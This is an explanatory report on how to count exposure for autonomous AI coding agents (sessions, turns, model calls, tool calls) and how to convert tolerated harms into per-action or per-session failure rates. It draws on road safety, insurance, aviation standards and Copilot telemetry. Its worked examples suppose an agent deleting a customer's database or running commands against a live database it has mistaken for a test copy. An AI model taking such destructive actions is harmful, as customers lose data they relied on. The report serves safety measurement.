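# Counting agent actions and tool calls as exposure for autonomous AI systems

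## What exposure means and what can be counted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by instructing other software to do things such as read a file, run a command or send a message. GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex all do this for programmers. The exposure of such a system is the number of opportunities to cause harm that it has had in a stated period, and an exposure unit is whatever counts as one opportunity. For a chatbot, the usual unit is the conversation. An agent may run hundreds of commands before it replies once, so an exposure figure for an agent means little without its unit.

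Road-safety researchers have worked with the idea of exposure since the 1970s. *Chapter 2. Definitions and Concepts*, a literature review from the US Federal Highway Administration, includes definitions by Chapman and Hauer. Chapman (1973) defined exposure as the number of opportunities for accidents of a certain type in a given time and area. Hauer (1982) treated each opportunity as a statistical trial that either ends in an accident or does not. Risk is then the number of accidents divided by exposure. *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure to the risk of road accident* (2015) bases each trial on a countable event with limits in space and time, such as two road users coming close to each other.

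Researchers mostly agree on the theory but disagree widely on what to count. FHWA lists studies that measured pedestrian exposure in people, lanes crossed, miles, hours and resident population, and finds that the choice usually depended on what data they could feasibly collect. It also records an old dispute over whether a pedestrian counts as exposed on a pavement well away from traffic, or when crossing an empty street. Much the same question arises over whether to count an agent's action as exposure when it only reads a file.

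### The failure rate that a target implies

A safety target can start as a number of harms per year that somebody is prepared to tolerate. To test an agent against it, engineers need a rate, and the conversion takes one division:

highest acceptable failure rate = tolerated harms per year ÷ opportunities per year

Suppose a company sells a coding agent and will tolerate ten harmful failures a year, such as deleting a customer's database. Customers start 2 million sessions a year, where a session is one continuous interaction with the agent, so the limit is one harmful failure in 200,000 sessions. Each session contains an average of 20 tool calls, which are instructions from the model that software carries out. Measured over the resulting 40 million tool calls, the limit is one in 4 million. Both rates allow the same ten failures, although the second looks twenty times as strict. If a report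 says the agent fails "once in 200,000" without giving the unit, readers can't tell whether it is exactly at the limit or twenty times over, because one failure in 200,000 tool calls would mean 200 failures a year.

Nobody can check the target without a denominator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about automated driving, where US crash reporting provides incident counts without the number of miles driven. A system that drives more miles has more opportunities to produce a reportable crash, so the count reflects both how the system behaves and how much it is used. The paper extends the argument to deployed AI systems in general. If the invented company records eight incidents one year and sixteen the next, it may have a worse agent or it may have twice as many customers.

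Volume also determines which failures a test before release can catch. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) are concerned that a model can behave well in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. With the invented numbers, an agent that fails once in 40,000 tool calls would cause about 1,000 harmful failures a year, a hundred times more than the target allows. If its failures are independent, it would still have a nearly 80% chance of completing a test of 10,000 tool calls without a failure.

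The ten in the example is arbitrary, and most real systems have no such number. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI is a public decision, which engineers cannot make and companies should not certify for themselves. It also argues that no major jurisdiction has made this decision yet.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a quantitative safety objective in aviation as an upper limit on the average probability of an adverse event, usually normalised by exposure, which may be a duration or a count. For a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, the limit is one in a thousand per flight hour.

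The limit for each catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion per flight hour, a figure that came from dividing up a limit on total risk. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the British regulators who certified Concorde wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to stay within one in 10 million per flight hour. Analysing every hazard together proved impractical, so they assumed there were at most a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share. The FAA warns that these values are for assessing designs and are not accident-rate goals.

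They do have a fixed unit, the flight hour. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lets the evaluator choose a request, a session, a transaction or a decision as the unit, but the choice must be fixed before estimating anything. The framework then separates two probabilities that the simple formula combines: the chance that a failure occurs in a single exposure, and the chance that the failure leads to harm after the deployment's controls have acted. If a permission prompt stops nine failures in ten before they do damage, the invented company can tolerate ten times as many raw failures. The simple formula counts only the failures that cause harm with the controls in place.

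### The agent loop

Most of the candidate units for an agent are pieces of the loop in which it runs. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop for OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same one for Claude Code:

1. The user types a request. The agent's software combines it with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The result is the prompt.
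2. The software sends the prompt to the language model. This is a model call. The model returns either a final reply or a request for one or more tool calls.
3. If the model has requested tool calls, the software carries them out and adds their results to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt to the model, which makes a second model call, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the model returns text without any tool call, the loop ends and control goes back to the user.

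The model only produces text, and the software around it accesses files and the network. Bolin therefore counts changes to the user's machine as part of the agent's output, often the main part, along with its final message. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies, and Anthropic's development kit doesn't limit the number of round trips between model and tools unless the developer does.

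The software can also refuse a call. In Anthropic's version, a developer may block particular tools or require approval for them. When a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries something else. A log of requested calls can therefore contain more entries than a log of executed calls. The log of executed calls is the better source for measuring exposure, since a refused call changes nothing.

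### One bug fix, counted

A developer at a small online shop opens her coding agent and writes that the checkout applies discount codes twice. She asks for a fix. The first model call returns a request to search the code for the word "discount", and the software runs the search and feeds back what it finds. The second model call returns two requests at once, to read the checkout file and to read its tests. The third leads to a run of the tests, which fail, the fourth to an edit of the checkout file, and the fifth to another test run, which passes. The sixth returns plain text: the bug is gone, and would she like a pull request? (A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a software project, which goes to review before anyone merges it.)

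She says yes and asks the agent to tell the support team. The agent makes four more tool calls, one per model call. It commits the change to a new branch in her local copy of the code, pushes the branch to the shared repository, opens the pull request and posts a message in the support team's chat. An eleventh model call produces the closing reply.

| Unit | What counts as one | Number in the bug fix |
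|---|---|---|
| Session | A continuous interaction with an agent, made of one or more turns | 1 |
| Turn | One user request and everything the agent does before it hands back control | 2 |
| Model call | One inference request to a language model | 11 |
| Tool call | One instruction from the model that software carries out | 10 |
| Consequential action | A tool call that changes something outside the agent's own workspace or that nobody can easily undo | 3 |
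| Pull request | A proposed set of changes, submitted for review | 1 |

Only two of the eleven model calls followed directly from something the developer typed. The other nine were agent-initiated, meaning the agent's software made them without new human input. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a study of GitHub Copilot, Liu, Qiu and colleagues give the general rule that every turn opens with exactly one user-initiated model call and the agent initiates the rest. The number of calls that follow from one request is its fan-out. The first request had a fan-out of six model calls and six tool calls, and the second had five model calls and four tool calls. The two counts can differ because one model call can request several tools or none.

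The three consequential actions are the push, the pull request and the chat message, though classifying them this way takes some judgement. All three changed something outside the agent's workspace, and the support team may have read the message before anyone could delete it. The edit and the local commit stayed on the developer's machine, where she could reverse them. Anthropic's documentation classifies tools differently, to determine which can safely run at the same time. It treats reading and searching as read-only, and edits and shell commands as modifying state. Under that rule, seven of the ten calls would count as modifying, including two test runs that changed nothing important.

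Most of these units nest. A session contains turns, a turn contains model calls and tool calls, and consequential actions are a subset of the tool calls. Pull requests don't fit this nesting, because one pull request can combine the work of several requests, and a session can end without producing a pull request. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLogs*, a dataset of agent runs on the code-hosting site GitHub, that a reviewer of a pull request sees the changed lines but not the commands the agent ran while producing them.

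Even where the units do nest, they nest imperfectly. One shell command can start a script that deletes ten thousand files, yet it counts as one tool call. One of Anthropic's built-in tools launches a subagent, a second agent with its own loop, so a single tool call can contain dozens of others. At the top of the hierarchy, the "user" is sometimes a machine. On the GitHub platform that Richards and colleagues studied, a failed automated workflow or a security alert can start an agent without anyone typing a request.

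### One word, several units

Comparing figures across studies requires checking how each one defines "session" and "turn". Liu and colleagues use both words as in the table, and so do Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, a study of four Microsoft 365 applications. Bolin uses "turn" the same way, but in Codex the whole conversation is called a "thread".

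Richards and colleagues use "session" for a single execution of the agent, which most other studies call a turn, and "task" for what others call a session. They note the difference, but their data are still labeled this way.

Anthropic's documentation differs from the majority in another way. It defines a turn as one round trip inside the loop, from model output to tool results, so the setting that limits the number of turns does not count the final round, in which the model only writes text. However, a passage about queued messages on the same page uses "turn" for the whole run.

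The bug fix is one session of two turns for Liu and colleagues, one task of two sessions for Richards and colleagues, and eleven turns under Anthropic's main definition. Mixing these definitions produces errors. In *AgentLogs*, a session is a single request, while in the ordinary sense it is a whole conversation. If an analyst multiplied the paper's average number of tool calls per session by a count of conversations, and each conversation had two requests, as in the example, the estimate would be half the true exposure.

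Units can differ within a single study too. Three of the four logs that Arya and colleagues analysed record model calls, while the fourth, from a coding agent, records tool executions and other session events. The "depth" of a session is therefore the number of model calls for three of the products and the number of events for the coding agent.

Naming the units clearly does not settle which one tracks harm. A file search and a message to customers do not carry the same chance of disaster, which favours counting consequential actions rather than every tool call, if someone can identify those actions reliably. If failures cluster, with several in one session and none in the next thousand, the session may be the better denominator. The choice also depends on which figures are public. Some operators have published production counts of sessions, turns and calls, but a safety target also needs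 failure counts in the same unit.

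## The arithmetic that links failures per action to failures per session

The company in the worked example converted its limit of one harmful failure in 200,000 sessions to one in 4 million tool calls by dividing by 20. That works because both figures count failures. People often want to know the per-session failure rate instead, which is the share of sessions with at least one harmful failure. To calculate it from the per-action failure rate (harmful failures divided by tool calls), engineers need to know how long sessions are and whether failures tend to happen together.

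### From one call to a whole session

Suppose that every tool call has the same probability p of causing a harmful failure, and that the outcome of one call has no influence on any other. A single call passes without harm with probability 1 − p. Two calls both pass with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n calls in a session pass with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the session contains at least one failure, so:

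per-session failure rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When failures are rare, this is very nearly np. With two calls, for instance, the formula gives 2p − p². Adding the two probabilities counts a session twice if both calls fail, so the formula subtracts p², which is small because that hardly ever happens. The table applies the exact formula and the approximation to an agent that causes harm once in 100,000 tool calls.

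| Tool calls in the session (n) | Approximation np | Exact rate | Bad sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00400% | 0.00400% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 44 | 0.04400% | 0.04399% | 1 in 2,273 |
| 250 | 0.25000% | 0.24969% | 1 in 400 |

The agent is equally reliable in every call, yet it has one bad session in 25,000 if its users ask for small jobs and one in 400 if they ask for large ones. (The next section gives measured session lengths.)

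The approximation overstates the exact rate by a fraction of about np/2, which is an eighth of a percent in the longest of these sessions. It becomes inaccurate as np approaches one. For an agent that causes harm once in 1,000 calls, np is 25% over 250 calls, while the exact rate is 22%. Over 2,000 calls, np is 200%, which is impossible for a probability, and the exact rate is 86%.

The probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, even when the events influence one another. An engineer who knows the average failure rate per call can therefore use np as an upper limit on the share of bad sessions. If only the share of bad sessions is known, the same inequality gives a lower limit on the failure rate per call. For example, if one session in 400 goes wrong and sessions have 250 calls, the failure rate is at least one per 100,000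 calls, and it may be much higher if the bad sessions contain many failures each.

### Expected harms and the chance of any harm

The product np is also the expected number of failures in a session, meaning the average over many sessions. As an expected number, np is exact even when calls are dependent. The expected number of harms over a year is p times the year's tool calls.

For a large deployment, the expected number of harms and the chance of at least one are very different figures. If the invented company runs exactly at its limit, it expects ten harms a year from 40 million tool calls, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%, assuming independence. Halving the failure rate cuts the expected number to five, but lowers the chance of at least one only to 99.3%. The expected number is therefore the better measure when a company expects some harms and wants to have fewer.

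The chance of at least one failure matters more when a single failure would be a disaster. Suppose the company also wants to keep the chance of a failure that destroys every customer's data below 10% in a given year. The expected number of such failures that year then has to stay below about 0.105, which over 40 million calls means no more than one failure per 380 million calls.

### When one mistake leads to another

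The assumption that an agent's calls fail independently is doubtful. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the reliability of safety software, explains that ordinary software which fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, and that its failures are random because of the process that supplies the inputs. A language model may respond differently to the same prompt, but the calls in a session share much of their input because the agent's software sends the conversation so far with every model call. For example, an agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy may well continue to treat it as one for the next twenty calls.

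Clustering is the tendency of failures to fall in the same sessions. Its effect on the per-session rate follows from counting the same failures in two ways. Let m be the average number of harmful failures in a bad session, that is, one with at least one failure. The expected number of failures per session is then the share of bad sessions multiplied by m. It is also np, with n as the average length if sessions differ. So:

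per-session failure rate = np ÷ m

When failures are independent and np is small, m is barely above one and can be ignored. But if sessions have 44 calls, one in 100,000 calls fails, and bad sessions average 11 failures each, then one in 25,000 sessions is bad, compared with one in 2,273 under independence. In 25 million sessions, 11,000 failures would fall in 1,000 bad sessions. If the failures were independent, the same number would be spread over about 11,000 sessions, nearly all with a single failure.

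Whether the clustered agent is any safer depends on the harm. If each failure deletes another customer's records, 11 failures cause 11 harms, clustered or not. If the agent deletes one database and then runs ten more commands against it, the first command did all the damage, and counting 11 harms overstates it. A company has to decide which case applies before it can use its own target. A limit of ten failures a year in 2 million sessions allows one bad session in 200,000 only if each failure happens in a separate session. If failures come five to a session, the limit allows two bad sessions a year, or one in a million.

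### Why a million tool calls can be weak evidence

Clustering also affects how much a test can show. Researchers who survey schools or medical practices have the same difficulty, since pupils in one class resemble each other more than pupils picked at random do. They correct for it with the design effect, a number that measures how much information they lose by sampling in groups. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard formula for groups of equal size. Applied to sessions of n tool calls, it is:

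design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Rho (ρ) is the correlation between two members of the same group. When ρ is zero, two calls from one session are no more alike than two calls from different sessions, and the design effect is one. When ρ is one, all calls in a session have the same outcome, and the design effect is n. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect, which gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. If the groups differ in size, the paper suggests using the average group size for n, or the maximum for a more cautious estimate.

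When groups are large, even a small correlation within them can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* reports a survey of 536 people in 12 sections, an average of 44.7 per section. The researchers had not recorded who belonged to which section, so they could not measure ρ and tried a range of values instead. With ρ at 0.01, the design effect was 1.44 and the effective sample was about 373 people. With ρ at 0.10, the design effect rose to 5.37 and the effective sample fell to about 100.

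The next table does the same calculation for a million tool calls, divided among sessions in three ways.

| Sessions | Tool calls in each | Effective number of calls at ρ = 0.01 | At ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 4 | 971,000 | 769,000 |
| 4,000 | 250 | 287,000 | 38,600 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

All three tests include a million tool calls, but the last one provides only as much information as a few hundred or a few thousand independent calls. Letting its 20 sessions run for longer would barely help, because the effective number of calls can never exceed the number of sessions divided by ρ. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all patients in a practice are identical and there is no point in measuring more than one of them.

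The figures in the bottom row are probably too pessimistic. The formula gives every pair of calls in a session the same correlation, but two calls 40,000 steps apart may be only weakly correlated. The values of ρ also don't come from agents. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, with a very wide range, but those are correlations between people. Tests of whether an agent's steps fail independently appear later, with the evidence on failures.

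### Long sessions supply most of the calls

Real sessions vary in length, which can mislead anyone who samples a log. Arratia and Goldstein (2010), in *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility*, illustrate this with a cafeteria survey. An interviewer asks 100 students how many people sat at their table. Twenty ate alone, thirty in pairs, thirty in threes and twenty in fours, so the average answer is 2.5. But the students occupied 20 tables for one, 15 for two, 10 for three and 5 for four, so the average across the 50 tables is two. The survey average is higher because it counts each table once for every student who sat there.

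Drawing tool calls at random from a log has the same effect. A session with 250 calls is 250 times as likely to come up as a session with one. This is length bias. Arratia and Goldstein derive the average that results, which for sessions of length n is:

expected session length of a randomly drawn tool call = E[n²] ÷ E[n]

Here E[n] is the average session length and E[n²] is the average of the squared lengths. Suppose that out of every 100 sessions, 80 have 4 tool calls, 15 have 44 and 5 have 250. The average session has 22.3 calls and the average of the squares is 3,428, so E[n²]/E[n] is about 154. The five longest sessions in every hundred contain more than half of all tool calls, although most sessions have only 4.

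An analyst who mistakes 154 for the average session length and multiplies it by the number of sessions will overstate exposure almost sevenfold. For 2 million sessions, the estimate would be 307 million tool calls instead of 45 million. The error grows with the spread of session lengths and disappears only if all sessions are equally long. The ratio between the two averages can be anything from one to infinity, according to Arratia and Goldstein's analysis.

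Statisticians have found this bias in many settings. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) mentions textile sampling, which can favour long fibres, and shopping mall interviews, where the people who stay longest are the most likely to meet an interviewer. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies the same mathematics to users of AI. It represents knowledge as points on a line and lets tasks fall anywhere on that line, so more tasks fall in wide gaps between points than in narrow ones. As a result, users face more uncertainty, on average, than the average gap would suggest.

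The length-biased average is appropriate for describing the conditions under which the agent usually acts, such as how much earlier conversation is in the prompt, because most of its actions take place in long sessions.

Incidents are also more common in long sessions. *On Set Size Distribution Estimation and the Characterization of Large Networks* (2012) gives the probability that a set of i items turns up in a sample as 1 − (1 − p)^i, where p is the chance of drawing any one item. If failures strike calls at random, the same formula gives the probability that a session of i calls contains at least one failure, where p is the chance that any one call fails. This probability rises with the number of calls. In the example above, over half of all failures would occur in the longest 5% of sessions even if the agent were no more prone to error there. To conclude from incident reports that long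 sessions make the agent more error-prone, an investigator would have to show that their share of failures exceeds their share of calls.

Length bias also explains why the design effect can be much larger than m. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that another call in the session fails, given that one has failed. The design effect is then roughly the average number of failures per bad session, weighting each session by its number of failures. If nine bad sessions have one failure each and a tenth has 101, the plain average m is 11, so the share of sessions that are bad is np/11. The weighted average is about 93, because 101 of the 110 failures happened in one session. An estimate of p from such data is about as uncertain as an estimate from 1/93 as many independent calls.

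### What a test without failures can show

Even if tests before a release produce no harmful failures, the failure rate may be above zero. If N independent trials produce no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/N.

The rule comes from the formula for a session without failures, which gives (1 − p)^N as the probability that N trials all pass. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true failure rate were higher than that, all N trials would pass less than one time in twenty.

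For a test of 10,000 tool calls, the bound is one failure in 3,333. The invented company needs to show one in 4 million, which is 1,200 times stricter, so it would have to complete 12 million tool calls without a harmful failure. At 20 calls per session, that is 600,000 sessions. Testing against the per-session limit of one in 200,000 also requires 600,000 sessions, so changing the unit doesn't reduce the amount of testing as long as failures are independent.

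Clustering of failures within sessions changes the bound on the per-action failure rate but not the bound on the per-session rate. Suppose a company tests an agent in 4,000 sessions of 250 calls each and sees no failures. If the sessions are independent and resemble the ones its customers will start, the company can put the per-session failure rate below one in 1,333. If it also treats the million tool calls as independent, it will claim a per-action rate below one in 333,333. But the correct per-action bound is 3m/N, where m is the average number of failures in a session that has any and N is the number of calls. If m is 11, the bound is only one in 30,303. The company can't correct its claim from its own results, because a test without any failures provides no information about m.

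This is a good reason to report clean tests in sessions, but the bound holds only for sessions of the length tested. If customers let the agent work for 2,500 calls at a time, 4,000 clean sessions of 250 calls do not support a claim about the customers' sessions.

Drug regulators have dealt with the same gap between trials and use. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, guidance tells companies to apply the rule of three to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, and advises against dividing the number of spontaneous reports by the number of users. The paper notes that the rule can overstate a side effect's frequency. A company that divides customer complaints about its agent by tool calls may instead underestimate the failure rate, because it doesn't know how many failures went unreported.

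### What other fields divide by

This arithmetic doesn't determine which unit a company should use. Insurers face the same choice when they set prices, and their main criterion applies well to agents. Werner and Modlin, in the actuarial textbook *Ratemaking*, define an exposure as the basic unit that measures a policy's exposure to loss. They say it should be directly proportional to expected loss, so a policy with two exposures should have twice the expected loss of a similar policy with one. The reason, according to the actuarial paper *Exposure Bases*, is that the cost of passing a risk to someone else should be proportional to the loss expected from it.

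Home insurers measure exposure in house-years, each of which is one house insured for one year. Two years bring twice the expected loss of one. The value of the house would be a worse unit, because a $200,000 home has a higher expected loss than a $100,000 home but not necessarily double. Insurers instead use value to adjust the price per house-year. They could treat agents the same way, with a count of actions or tool calls as the unit and an adjustment for the type of tool or the permissions a customer has granted.

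Besides proportionality, insurers want a unit they can measure, and they are reluctant to give up an old one. Miles driven would probably track car accidents more closely than car-years do, but Werner and Modlin point out that asking drivers to estimate their mileage invites dishonest answers. They expected in-car devices to change this, and some long-haul trucking insurers already used miles. The ideal unit for product liability is the number of products in use, but manufacturers seldom know it, so insurers use sales instead. Sales work better for a cup of coffee than for a lawnmower, which may last many years.

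Insurance for injured workers uses payroll to measure exposure. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001), a textbook chapter, gives the reason for using payroll rather than the number of employees: benefits depend on wages, and payroll changes with wages. In the 1980s, insurers faced pressure to switch to hours worked for medical cover because firms with high union wages seemed to be paying too much. Insurers kept payroll, partly because switching would have been difficult, and adjusted their other pricing factors.

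The FAA's design limits for aircraft are rates per flight hour, while airline accident statistics commonly use departures, because much of the danger is in take-off and landing. A one-hour flight and a ten-hour flight each involve one landing, so if the landing gear fails equally often on both, its failure rate per hour is ten times as high on the short one. Hours are the fairer measure for a fault that can develop at any moment in the air. An agent's session has both kinds of risk, because the agent interprets the request once, near the beginning, and can then go wrong on every later call.

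Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems choose between measuring failures per demand and failures per hour. A demand is an event that requires the system to act, such as pressure rising above a set point. IEC 61508, the general international standard for such systems, defines its four safety integrity levels by the probability of dangerous failure on demand for systems that seldom have to act, and by the frequency of dangerous failure per hour for those that act often or continuously. In IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, the dividing line is one demand a year. Above that rate, engineers may use either measure for a system that acts only on demand, and the standard has no guidance on which to pick (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025, *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*). Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety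 instrumented systems*, calls the distinction in IEC 61508 "somewhat arbitrary".

The link between the two measures is the same multiplication as for an agent:

hazardous failures per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a valve that must open when gas pressure builds up in a flare system, which burns off excess gas. With two demands a year, the valve is allowed to fail on one demand in 200, which is level 2. With 20 demands a year, it is allowed to fail on only one in 2,000, which is level 3. Both limits work out to one failure in a hundred years, and a mechanical backup must also fail before any harm occurs. One failure in a hundred years is about 1.1 failures per million hours, which is level 1 in the hourly table. The valve could therefore have a requirement of level 1, 2 or 3 for the same physical risk, depending on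 the unit and the number of demands.

Agents are firmly at the high-demand end. As customers use an agent more, a limit on harms per month stays the same, but the required rate per tool call becomes stricter. For a valve with 20 demands a year, the usual formulas require about 36 tests a year, which would be impractical and wear out the equipment. The white paper instead suggests giving credit for real demands that the valve handled successfully. An operator that logs its agent's work can do the same with every harmless session, if it can reliably detect the harmful ones.

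The standard's average probability of failure on demand doesn't carry over to agents. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that it measures unavailability, the chance that equipment is out of action when needed. Software that restarts between widely spaced demands is always available by this measure, so it scores zero even if it often gives a wrong response. Likewise, an agent that deletes the wrong file was available when it did so, and the measure doesn't count the failure. The useful figure for an agent is the probability of a bad outcome per call, which can be converted into a rate per hour only if we know how many calls the agent makes in an hour.

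### When harm does not rise in step with use

The road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer, who defined exposure as a series of trials, argued in *Exposure and accident rate* that the relationship between the number of accidents and the amount of traffic is rarely linear. He called this relationship the safety performance function. When it is curved, the same road has different accident rates at different levels of use.

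Suppose a road has ten crashes a year when it carries 10,000 vehicles a day, and fifteen when it carries 20,000. The crash rate per vehicle is a quarter lower at the higher volume, even if nobody has improved the road. If the council had resurfaced the road while traffic grew, it might wrongly attribute the lower rate to the resurfacing. *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist* (2013) uses the term "safety in numbers" when accidents increase less than in proportion to traffic.

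Researchers disagree about how much of the pattern is real. Af Wåhlberg, in *Accident exposure association*, complains that some treat it almost as a law of nature for individual drivers and use it to argue that older drivers are no worse than younger ones. He suggests another explanation. Drivers tend to drive more as they get older, so the low-mileage group contains many beginners, who may crash more per mile because they lack experience.

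His objection applies almost unchanged to agents. If an operator finds fewer failures per call in long sessions, the agent may become more reliable later in a task. Or experienced users may be starting the long sessions and writing better instructions. To separate these explanations, the operator would have to compare sessions in which similar users gave the agent similar tasks.

A small model shows how easily an agent's safety performance function can make both per-session and per-call rates misleading. Suppose an agent misreads the request in one session in 10,000 and does one harmful thing as a result. It also causes harm at random once in 100,000 tool calls. The expected number of harms in a session of n calls is then 1/10,000 + n/100,000. This gives 14 expected harms in 100,000 sessions of 4 calls, and 260 in 100,000 sessions of 250 calls. In the long sessions, the agent appears almost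 nineteen times as dangerous per session but more than three times as safe per call. The rates change even though the agent's behaviour doesn't, because a single rate can't describe both kinds of failure.

### Actions or sessions

The best argument for counting actions is that the count rises when the agent does more work. If the invented company's customers start the same 2 million sessions next year but the average length doubles to 40 calls, exposure measured in sessions stays the same while exposure measured in tool calls doubles. The expected number of harms also doubles if each call carries its own risk. Payroll has the same advantage over the number of employees as a measure of exposure. Counting tool calls also lets us compare a product for quick edits with one that works through the night. Comparing them by session would mostly reflect the size of the jobs.

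An action count is a weak measure of exposure because the company's own software determines it. If an update makes the agent read some files twice, the average session might grow from 20 calls to 30 while the number of harmful failures stays the same. The failure rate per action would drop by a third, but customers would be no safer. The company could therefore report every call honestly and still end up with a flattering rate. Combining ten commands into one script would raise the rate and make the agent look worse. Counting only consequential actions would reduce the problem, since extra file reads would no longer dilute the rate.

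The number of sessions is harder to inflate in this way, and sessions are closer to the independent trials that the statistics require, because two sessions by different users on different projects have much less in common than two consecutive calls. A test with no failures also gives an upper bound on the failure rate per session without any guess about how failures cluster. For many harms, the victim would also count sessions rather than actions. A customer who has lost a database will probably not care how many commands the agent ran.

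But counting sessions treats one with 4 calls the same as one with 250, which is a serious defect if risk accumulates with every call. Sessions also have no natural end, since a user can keep one open for a week or start a new one for each question, and operators define the word differently. To check how much this matters, an operator could group its sessions by number of calls and plot the harmful failures per session. The plot would favour tool calls as the unit if failures rose in proportion to session length, and sessions if failures stayed flat. Under the small model above, failures would rise steadily from a starting point above zero, and the operator would need one rate for sessions and another for calls.

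Werner and Modlin note that insurers already use different exposure units for different parts of the same commercial package policy. Similarly, a company running an agent might count sessions for harms from misunderstanding the request, and messages sent for harms from messages. At a minimum, it could publish its total sessions, tool calls, harmful failures and bad sessions for the same period. Dividing harmful failures by bad sessions gives m, and anyone could then calculate the failure rate per tool call or per session.

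## How many calls one request sets off: operators' telemetry

The session lengths in the last section's examples (4, 44 and 250 calls) come from telemetry on agents in everyday use. Telemetry is the usage data that software sends to its operator. A median turn of GitHub Copilot has 4 tool calls, and a whole Copilot session averages 44. On a platform run by the Chinese company Ant Group, one session in a hundred reaches 250 model calls. The engineers who published these figures mostly wanted to run their servers more efficiently and hardly mentioned safety, but they counted sessions, turns and calls, which are the units needed to calculate exposure.

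### One week of GitHub Copilot

Liu and colleagues have the largest data set, which covers use of Copilot's coding agent in the programming editors Visual Studio and VS Code in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The sample contains 3.2 million users, 13.5 million sessions, 95.1 million turns, 760.5 million model calls and 774.7 million tool calls. Users averaged about four sessions and 242 tool calls that week.

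Averages describe the individual sessions poorly, because most are short and a few are very long:

| Copilot, June 2026 | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | 3 | 6.1 | 15 |
| Model calls per session | 15 | 40.6 | 100.5 |
| Tool calls per session | 13 | 43.6 | 111.4 |
| Model calls per turn | 4.5 | 6.6 | 15.9 |
| Tool calls per turn | 4 | 7.6 | 21 |

The discount-code bug fix, with 2 turns, 11 model calls and 10 tool calls, would be slightly shorter than the median session. One session in ten has more than 111 tool calls. Developers run fewer but longer sessions at weekends. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may take on more ambitious jobs when nobody interrupts them.

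The agent initiates 87% of all model calls. This matches the weekly totals, in which each of the 95.1 million turns opens with one user-initiated call and the agent initiates the other 665.4 million calls, or 87.5% of the total. An operator that measured exposure in user messages would record one event for every eight model calls.

Time is an even worse unit. The median session lasts 4.2 minutes and the average one 62.6 minutes, mainly because people walk away and come back. In sessions with more than one turn, the user is idle for a median of 80% of the time. Flight hours work for aircraft because the aircraft is flying the whole time, but an hour of a Copilot session could contain several hundred tool calls or none.

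### Why the averages disagree

The totals don't match the averages. Dividing 774.7 million tool calls by 13.5 million sessions gives about 57 tool calls per session, but the mean in the table is 43.6. Model calls (56 against 40.6) and turns (7.0 against 6.1) are also higher when calculated from the totals.

Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their method suggests a possible reason. To protect confidentiality, they analysed only a sampled subset of the traces, "except when computing aggregate metrics". The totals would then describe the whole data set, itself a sample of Copilot's traffic, while the averages would describe only the subset. Sampling alone probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because a large random subset should have nearly the same average as the full data set. The subset may therefore have left out some of the longest sessions or cut them short.

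A chart of averages over the week gives a third set of figures, between 23 and 34 tool calls per session. The chart may count a long session separately in every hour or day in which it was active, which would make these figures low, but that is also a guess. The median turn also differs, with 4.5 model calls and 4 tool calls in the table but 3 of each in the text. No single turn can have 4.5 calls, so the table may average its medians over days or sessions.

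The right figure for the week's exposure in tool calls is the total of 774.7 million. Multiplying 13.5 million sessions by the lower average of 43.6 calls gives 589 million, which is 186 million too few. The choice of average matters less for the per-session failure rate. If failures are independent, an agent that causes harm once in 100,000 tool calls would have about one bad session in 2,300 at the lower average and one in 1,700 at the higher, and few estimates of p will be accurate enough for that difference to matter.

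### Other agents in the same units

The number of model calls per request varied widely across the four Microsoft 365 applications that Arya and colleagues studied. Deep Research, which answers a request through a long series of model calls and searches of a company's data, makes an average of 9.38 model calls per user turn, and the software initiates 89.3% of them. Enterprise Chat, included for comparison as the least agentic of the four, averages 2.49 calls per turn, and 59.9% of its calls happen without a new message from the user. Counting each message as one model call would therefore be inaccurate even for an ordinary office chatbot.

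Enterprise Assistant has a median of one model call per session and a 90th percentile of 28. Its users seem to ask single questions in some sessions and hand over longer jobs in others. The coding agent, whose log has no model calls, has a median of 10 tool calls per session. Its average is about 116, calculated from 8,157 sessions with 1.12 million events, 84.2% of which are tool executions.

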